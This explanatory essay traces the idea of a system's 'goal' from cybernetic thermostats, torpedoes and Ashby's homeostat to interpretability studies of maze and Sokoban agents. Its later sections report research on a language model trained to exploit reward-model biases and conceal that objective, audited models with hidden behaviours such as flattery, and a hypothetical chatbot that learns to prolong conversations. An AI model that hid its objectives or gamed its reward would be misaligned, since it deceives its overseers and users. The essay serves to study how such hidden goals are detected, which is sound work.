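A system can also have a represented target, a signal or stored state that specifies what the rest of the system should bring about. A digital thermostat stores the number 20 and compares it with a sensor's reading. If someone changes the number to 18, the same circuits will let the room cool to 18.

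Finally, an observer can ascribe a purpose to a system. A landlord may have installed the thermostat to stop the pipes from freezing, while the tenant says it is there to save fuel. Neither purpose has to correspond to anything inside the thermostat.

| Sense of "goal" | Thermostat | Homing torpedo |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in set point | a strip that breaks the circuit at 20 degrees | a spring, balanced against water pressure, that holds the depth |
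| Represented target | a stored number | the noise of a ship's propeller, which controls the rudder |
| Ascribed purpose | stopping the pipes from freezing | sinking enemy ships |

When something goes wrong, the target a device follows can differ from the purpose people have for it. If the thermostat's contact slips and the room settles at 30 degrees, the set point has changed but the landlord's purpose has not. A torpedo that turns towards the propeller of the ship that fired it is following its target correctly but defeating the navy's purpose.

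McCulloch drew part of this distinction in his 1953 summary of the Macy conferences. He wrote that negative feedback always determines some state for a system to seek, but he kept the word "servomechanism" for devices in which signals from another source determine that state. The digital thermostat is a servomechanism in this sense, but the metal strip is not. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions* credits the physiologist Walter Cannon with noticing that demands on a living body may also alter the value it maintains.

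### Purpose as the correction of error

Most scientists of the 1940s distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to make a later event the cause of an earlier one. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to rescue the idea with feedback in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). A torpedo chasing a ship turns because of the present difference between its course and the direction of the ship, so the future collision doesn't have to cause the turn. The paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

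The definition of teleological behaviour came in steps. Behaviour is any change in an object with respect to its surroundings, and it is active if the object supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if negative feedback controls it, so that the remaining error guides what the object does next.

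Suppose a torpedo is pointing e degrees away from a ship and corrects its course by k times the error at each step. The new error is

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − k) eₜ

| Strength of correction | Successive errors, in degrees |
|---|---|
| k = 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| k = 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 |
| k = 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 |

With k at 1.5, the torpedo overshoots but still closes in on its target. At 2.5, it swings further away each time, although every correction is in the right direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared these swings to the movements of a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more as he lifts a glass of water to his mouth. They suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control this kind of feedback. The torpedo example shows that a system can have a target it never reaches.

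Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow did not think that every machine has a purpose. A clock moves in an orderly way, but not towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun for a purpose, but can also fire it at random. A roulette wheel is designed to have no purpose. But they called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful".

This account uses all three senses of "goal". "May be interpreted" makes purpose something an observer ascribes, "intrinsically" places it in the machine, and the signals that guide the torpedo come from a target. The paper's method could not distinguish these senses, because it covered only an object's inputs and outputs and deliberately left out its structure. From outside, a metal strip and a digital thermostat, both set at 20 degrees, behave the same way. The classification also had trouble with actions such as a snake's strike, which is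 over too quickly for any correction. Rosenblueth and colleagues listed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback, a few lines after suggesting that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback.

McCulloch and Pitts gave their own definition of purposive behaviour in the same year, in one sentence near the end of their paper on nerve nets. They wrote that a system shows such behaviour if it responds to the difference between the signals coming into a net with loops and "certain activity within that net" in a way that reduces the difference. They thought that organisms have many such systems, which serve homeostasis, appetite and attention. The standard of comparison is inside the net, so their definition describes a represented target.

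Goals fit badly with the rest of McCulloch and Pitts's theory, because they treated every firing as an assertion, which leaves no room for a firing that specifies how things should be. Suppose a net's inner activity has the content "the room is at 20 degrees", but the incoming signals indicate that the room is colder. One net might change its inner activity to match the signals, as a person corrects a mistaken belief. Another might keep its inner activity the same and turn on the heater, as a person acts on a desire. The proposition is the same in both nets, and whether it works as a belief or a desire depends on whether the net changes its inner activity or the room.

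### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Taylor (1950) argued in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* that the definitions were far too broad. Under them, a motionless stone surrounded by moving objects exhibits behaviour, because it changes with respect to its surroundings. "Correlation" excludes very little, because almost any two things stand in some relation. A clock that happened to break down at midnight on 1 January would count as purposeful, because its final condition would correlate with an event. A roulette wheel with a weight fixed to one side would also count as purposeful.

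He also saw a difficulty with goals that do not exist. Someone can search a house for keys that are at the bottom of a lake. The search has a purpose, but the keys send no signals to guide it, and the searcher will never reach a definite position relative to them.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that Taylor objected to nearly everything in the 1943 paper. They accepted the weighted wheel as a case of purpose and put it, with the compass needle, in a new class of passive purposeful behaviour. They also held that an observer must be able to recognise purpose from the act alone, without studying or guessing at the object's structure. Taylor was not satisfied, and thought that anyone who picks out the goal of an inanimate object is tacitly relying on human purposes. His own account of purposive behaviour appealed to desires and beliefs, including beliefs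 that the person has never put into words, such as a man's belief that his chair will hold him.

The search for the keys is a serious problem for a definition that requires signals from the goal. It is less of a problem for McCulloch and Pitts's version, because a net could contain a pattern for the keys and keep searching as long as nothing matched it. But that version gives no reason why a weighted wheel should not count as having a goal, and later attempts to exclude such things have had little success.

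In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau compares a marble in a bowl with the kidneys and muscles that keep a mammal's blood at about 90 per cent water. The marble returns to the bottom whenever someone pushes it, and the blood seems to keep its balance in the same way, but most people would say that only the second system has a goal. The philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to separate the two by requiring more complexity, such as several independent forces. Bedau answers with a steel pendulum that hangs above a magnet. Gravity and magnetism independently return it to rest, but it has no goal. Nagel then required that the system's own construction produce the balance, as in a steam engine, which loses its steady speed if someone unhitches the governor. But the marble also depends on the bowl's construction, since it no longer returns to the centre if someone smashes the bowl.

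Saying that a system has a goal only if somebody cares about the result does not help either. Undiscovered organisms have goals that interest nobody, and caring where the marble ends up does not give the marble a goal. Bedau concludes that these definitions fail because they describe goals without reference to value.

Whether a marble in a bowl has a goal matters less to a safety inspector, who needs to know which obstacles will stop a moving object. A lorry rolling downhill is dangerous whether or not it has a goal. The rim of the bowl stops the marble, but a system that finds a new route whenever someone blocks the old one is much harder to contain. This difference is one of degree, and experiments can measure it.

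### Ashby's homeostat

Finding a new route does not require a represented target. Ross Ashby built the homeostat in the 1940s to show this, and described its behaviour in *Design for a Brain* (1952). Each of its units had a needle, and the needles moved one another through electrical connections. As long as every needle stayed near the centre, the connections stayed the same. If a needle went too far, a stepping switch called a uniselector changed some of the connections. If the new arrangement was no better, the switch moved again. Di Paolo (2006) describes this as double feedback, in which one loop corrects the system's state and a second changes the system itself when the first fails.

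In one test, unit 1 influenced unit 2, unit 2 influenced unit 3, and unit 3 influenced unit 1. Ashby then reversed the connection from 2 to 3 by hand:

| Stage | 1 moves 2 | 2 moves 3 | 3 moves 1 | Effect of a push on unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | the same way | the same way | the opposite way | comes back as a push against it |
| After the reversal | the same way | the opposite way | the opposite way | comes back as a push in the same direction |
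| After the switch has moved | the opposite way | the opposite way | the opposite way | comes back as a push against it |

The reversal made a stabilising loop unstable. The needles went out of range and the uniselector moved, eventually reversing the connection from unit 1 to unit 2, which compensated for the first reversal. Ashby compared this to an operation in which the surgeon Marina crossed two of the muscles that turn a monkey's eye. After the wound healed, the monkey's eyes still moved together.

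The homeostat had no plan for repairing itself and no description of the stable arrangement it would find. Successive trials in Ashby's scheme differed but did not get better, and the process stopped at the first one that worked. The only fixed standard was the limit on each needle's movement. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* says that the machine's essential values "may be interpreted" as a goal, the same phrase that caused trouble in 1943.

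Ashby also showed that the goal need not be in the machine alone. Suppose that a device changes its connections until its input stays between 0 and 10, and that the input depends on some outside quantity a:

input = 5a − 20

The device will then keep a between 4 and 6. If someone changes the formula to 5a + 5, the same device will keep a between −1 and 1. Its goal has changed from 5 to 0, although its internal limits are the same. Similarly, a machine that looks for bright places will seek red places if its sensor has a red filter and green places if the filter is green. An inspector who examined the machine but not the filter could not tell which colour it would seek.

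Ashby's later work on models does not show that a regulator must represent its goal, though it may seem to. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that, under broad conditions, any regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has the same structure as the system it regulates. By this reasoning, the best thermostat for a house would have to mirror how the house gains and loses heat. But the homeostat, which changed haphazardly from one arrangement to the next, was not the best possible regulator of any system. The theorem also concerns a model of the system being regulated, and even a perfect model of a house does not specify whether to keep it at 20 degrees or at 5.

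### Circular preferences

If an animal has several goals, it must sometimes choose between them. Economists usually describe such choices with a utility function, which gives the chosen option a higher number than the others. In *A Heterarchy of Values Determined by the Topology of Nervous Nets* (1945), McCulloch argued that a nervous system with only six neurons can make choices that no utility function can describe.

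His net has three feedback circuits, each with its own end, and a connection by which one circuit can block another. A simpler net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons shows the principle. Cells a, b and c fire when options A, B and C are available. Cells A, B and C carry out the choice:

A(t) = a(t − 1) and not c(t − 1)

B(t) = b(t − 1) and not a(t − 1)

C(t) = c(t − 1) and not b(t − 1)

| Options available | Cell A | Cell B | Cell C | Choice |
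|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | fires | silent | silent | A |
| B and C | silent | fires | silent | B |
| C and A | silent | silent | fires | C |

The net always makes the same choice from the same pair, and anyone who knows the wiring can predict it. Yet no utility function can describe these choices, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. No cell represents an overall goal either. The circle of preferences exists only in how the three blocking connections fit together.

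Such a chooser can lose money. If it has C, it will pay a penny to exchange it for B, another to exchange B for A, and a third to exchange A for C. It then has C again and three pence less. McCulloch saw this as consistency of a higher order, though many economists would call it irrational. He said that circular preferences had already turned up in experiments in aesthetics, economics and conditioned reflexes, and he thought a single instance was enough to show that values have no common scale.

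That conclusion holds for this creature, but we can infer little from it about how common such creatures are. McCulloch claimed in 1953 that a six-neuron net organised at random would have circular preferences half the time. A simple count gives a lower figure, one in four. Each of the three pairs can go either way, which makes eight possible sets of preferences, and two of them are circular.

Changing one connection removes the circle of preferences. If a blocks C, instead of c blocking A, the net prefers A to B and C, and B to C. Assigning 3, 2 and 1 to A, B and C now describes its choices perfectly, but still no cells hold those numbers. So even a utility function that fits a system's choices may be only a purpose that an observer has ascribed to it.

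### What training leaves behind

Ashby also trained the homeostat. He pushed unit 1 and watched unit 2. If they moved the same way, he punished the machine by forcing unit 3 to an extreme position, which made the uniselector change the connections. After two punishments, unit 2 moved the opposite way to unit 1 in the remaining tests. The machine kept the new connections because they no longer led to punishment. It did not contain Ashby's rule, and it would have kept the same connections under any other rule they happened to satisfy.

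Developers who train a neural network with rewards face the same uncertainty. They know what they rewarded, which is a fact about their own purpose, but they may not know what set point the training produced or whether the network represents a target at all. This similarity does not show that their methods descend from Ashby's.

For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained networks to move a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In the version that others later studied in detail, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right during training, so "find the cheese" and "go to the top right" fit equally well. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

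Ulisse Mini and colleagues examined this network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). Each of its layers consists of channels, which are grids of numbers laid out like the maze. In a layer about halfway through the network, they found 11 channels out of 128 that tracked the position of the cheese. When they changed the numbers in these channels without moving the cheese, the mouse often went to the place that the altered channels marked. Changing a single number in one channel was sometimes enough. The control was partial, and it worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right.

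This is good evidence for a represented target. As with the digital thermostat, the researchers changed one internal state and the rest of the network steered toward a different place. But the channels alone do not make the cheese a goal, because a network that had learned to avoid cheese would also need to represent its location and could have 11 channels just like these. The interventions show that this network uses them to approach the cheese.

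The mouse's tendency to go to the corner was just as real, but Mini and colleagues identified circuitry only for the cheese. The network may also represent the corner in some way they did not find. Or it may simply have learned to favour moves up and to the right, in which case the corner is a set point, like the bottom of the bowl.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues at DeepMind showed in 2019 that a network could learn to play well from rewards alone, with no built-in method for planning. The network also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move.

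In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Thomas Bush and colleagues looked for the plans inside a network that played on eight-by-eight boards with four boxes. The network had three layers, which it ran three times for each move. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these predictions gave a route for the player and one for each box before the player made the moves. The network extended the routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the marked squares, and changed them when they ran into an obstacle.

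When the researchers added the pattern for a different route to the network's activations, the network often followed that route, even when it was longer than the one it would otherwise have taken. So the plans affect what the network does. In a related study, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues found that a network with 1.29 million parameters often wasted moves at the start of a puzzle by walking back and forth. It did this less when the researchers gave it time to compute first, which suggests that it had been pacing to gain that time.

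A stored route is a represented target for the moves along it, but it is less clear that the network represents the goal those moves serve. The marked squares are part of the input, like the noise that guides a torpedo, and the tendency to move boxes to them may be built into the weights. The probes decode plans such as "this box will go left", but not the general goal that all boxes should be on marked squares. Someone could therefore find every plan the network makes and still have to infer its final goal from what the plans have in common.

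### A hidden objective

A language model's goal might be much more abstract than a square on a board. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic made a model that tries to exploit errors in reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. They then tested whether auditors could find this goal.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents saying that reward models have 52 peculiar biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to behave in line with 47 of these biases and to avoid revealing its objective. They never rewarded it for exploiting the other five, but it did so anyway. This is the best evidence that it had acquired a general objective of doing whatever reward models like, because 47 separate habits would not explain why it exploited the other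 five biases.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts that made the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model concealed the objective less consistently when writing as the user than when writing as the assistant.

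Some of the autoencoders' features were active on text about the biases of reward models. Such a feature is a valuable clue, but we would expect to find it in any model trained on those documents. It would also be active if a researcher asked a model to write a report on the biases. The feature became evidence of a goal only when the auditors connected it with the model's behaviour.

A larger test, *AuditBench*, followed in 2026. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering its users or opposing the regulation of AI. An AI agent then investigated them with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only let it question the model in many different ways. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were easier to audit than those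 that had learned it from examples. This suggests that the 2025 success depended partly on how Marks and colleagues had taught the objective. Documents may leave behind features that are easy to name because they state a goal in words, whereas examples only show the behaviour.

### Do language models have utilities?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made a broader claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes and asked which of the two they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some inconsistency. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, and the probability that a model prefers A to B is

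P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert a distance into a probability. If A averages 2, B averages 1 and both spreads are 1, the model should choose A about 76 per cent of the time.

The formula cannot describe McCulloch's six-neuron net. If the three spreads are equal, the best fit gives A, B and C the same utility and predicts even odds for each pair, though the net always makes the same choice between any two. Large language models fitted much better. For the largest ones, fewer than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes produced circular preferences, compared with 25 per cent if each choice were random. Probes could also read the utilities from the models' activations, more accurately in larger models. In open-ended questions, where the outcomes were possible answers, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more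 than 60 per cent of the time.

Random answers would be unlikely to produce these results. But a program that always chooses the outcome with the shorter description would never produce circular preferences either, and it has no goal concerning the outcomes. Consistency shows that the choices follow a ranking, but not that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly. The open-ended questions come closer to testing this, but answering a question is different from working towards an outcome over many steps and despite obstacles.

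Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that language models' stated preferences often change with the format of the question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between two options, and it seemed to value human lives differently depending on the country. When Khan and colleagues allowed a neutral answer, the results changed considerably. A forced choice can make a slight leaning in the wording look like a settled value.

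The method also treats some inconsistency as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. If a model always picks the first option, the combined result is 50 per cent for each, and the formula gives them equal utility. This is a reasonable way to cancel the effect of order, but the model may not be indifferent in any other sense, and in a real decision it would take whichever option came first.

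A utility function of this kind is an attributed purpose, and it is useful if it predicts choices in new situations. The probes suggest that large models also represent how desirable an outcome is. It would take interventions to establish whether that rating guides their actions or only their answers about which outcome is better, because a model could rate outcomes consistently without acting to bring them about.

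### The case for looking inside

Experiments with mazes and Sokoban show that some networks represent targets and that researchers can find and change those representations. There is also a general reason to expect such representations in capable systems. A thermostat's metal strip maintains one temperature until someone moves the contact, but a system that pursues a different goal with each instruction, as today's language models do, needs some state that varies with the instruction. Researchers can look for that state by comparing the system's internal activity in the same situation under different instructions.

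Planning is a further reason to look for a represented target, because a system that compares several possible plans must have some way of ranking them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, defined an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Anything that meets this definition has a represented target, but a given model may not meet it, and the target may not be a single feature with a readable label. The 11 cheese channels, for example, were redundant, so changing only some of them left others marking the true position.

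An auditor who finds a feature in a model can easily mistake the feature's topic for the model's goal. Suppose a feature for fraud is active while a model handles a company's accounts. The model may be planning fraud, checking for it, or reading an email that warns about it. A researcher could distinguish these cases by strengthening the feature and observing whether the model hides payments or reports them.

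Conversely, a model may have such a goal even if nobody can find a feature for it. The homeostat had no component for its stable arrangement, and the mouse went to the corner whether or not the network represented corners. Suppose developers reward a chatbot for long conversations. It may learn to end each answer with a question, leave a problem half solved and bring up a new subject when the user says goodbye. Together these habits keep the user talking, but there may be no feature for prolonging conversations, because each habit responds to its own cue.

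A researcher can find a goal of that kind by disturbing the system and seeing what it restores. They could forbid the chatbot to ask questions, then have the user leave early, then limit the length of its answers. If the conversations become shorter each time, the chatbot had some habits that happened to lengthen them. If it keeps finding other ways to make them long, it has that goal at least in the sense that a thermostat has one, and failing to find a feature that represents the goal should not reassure anybody.
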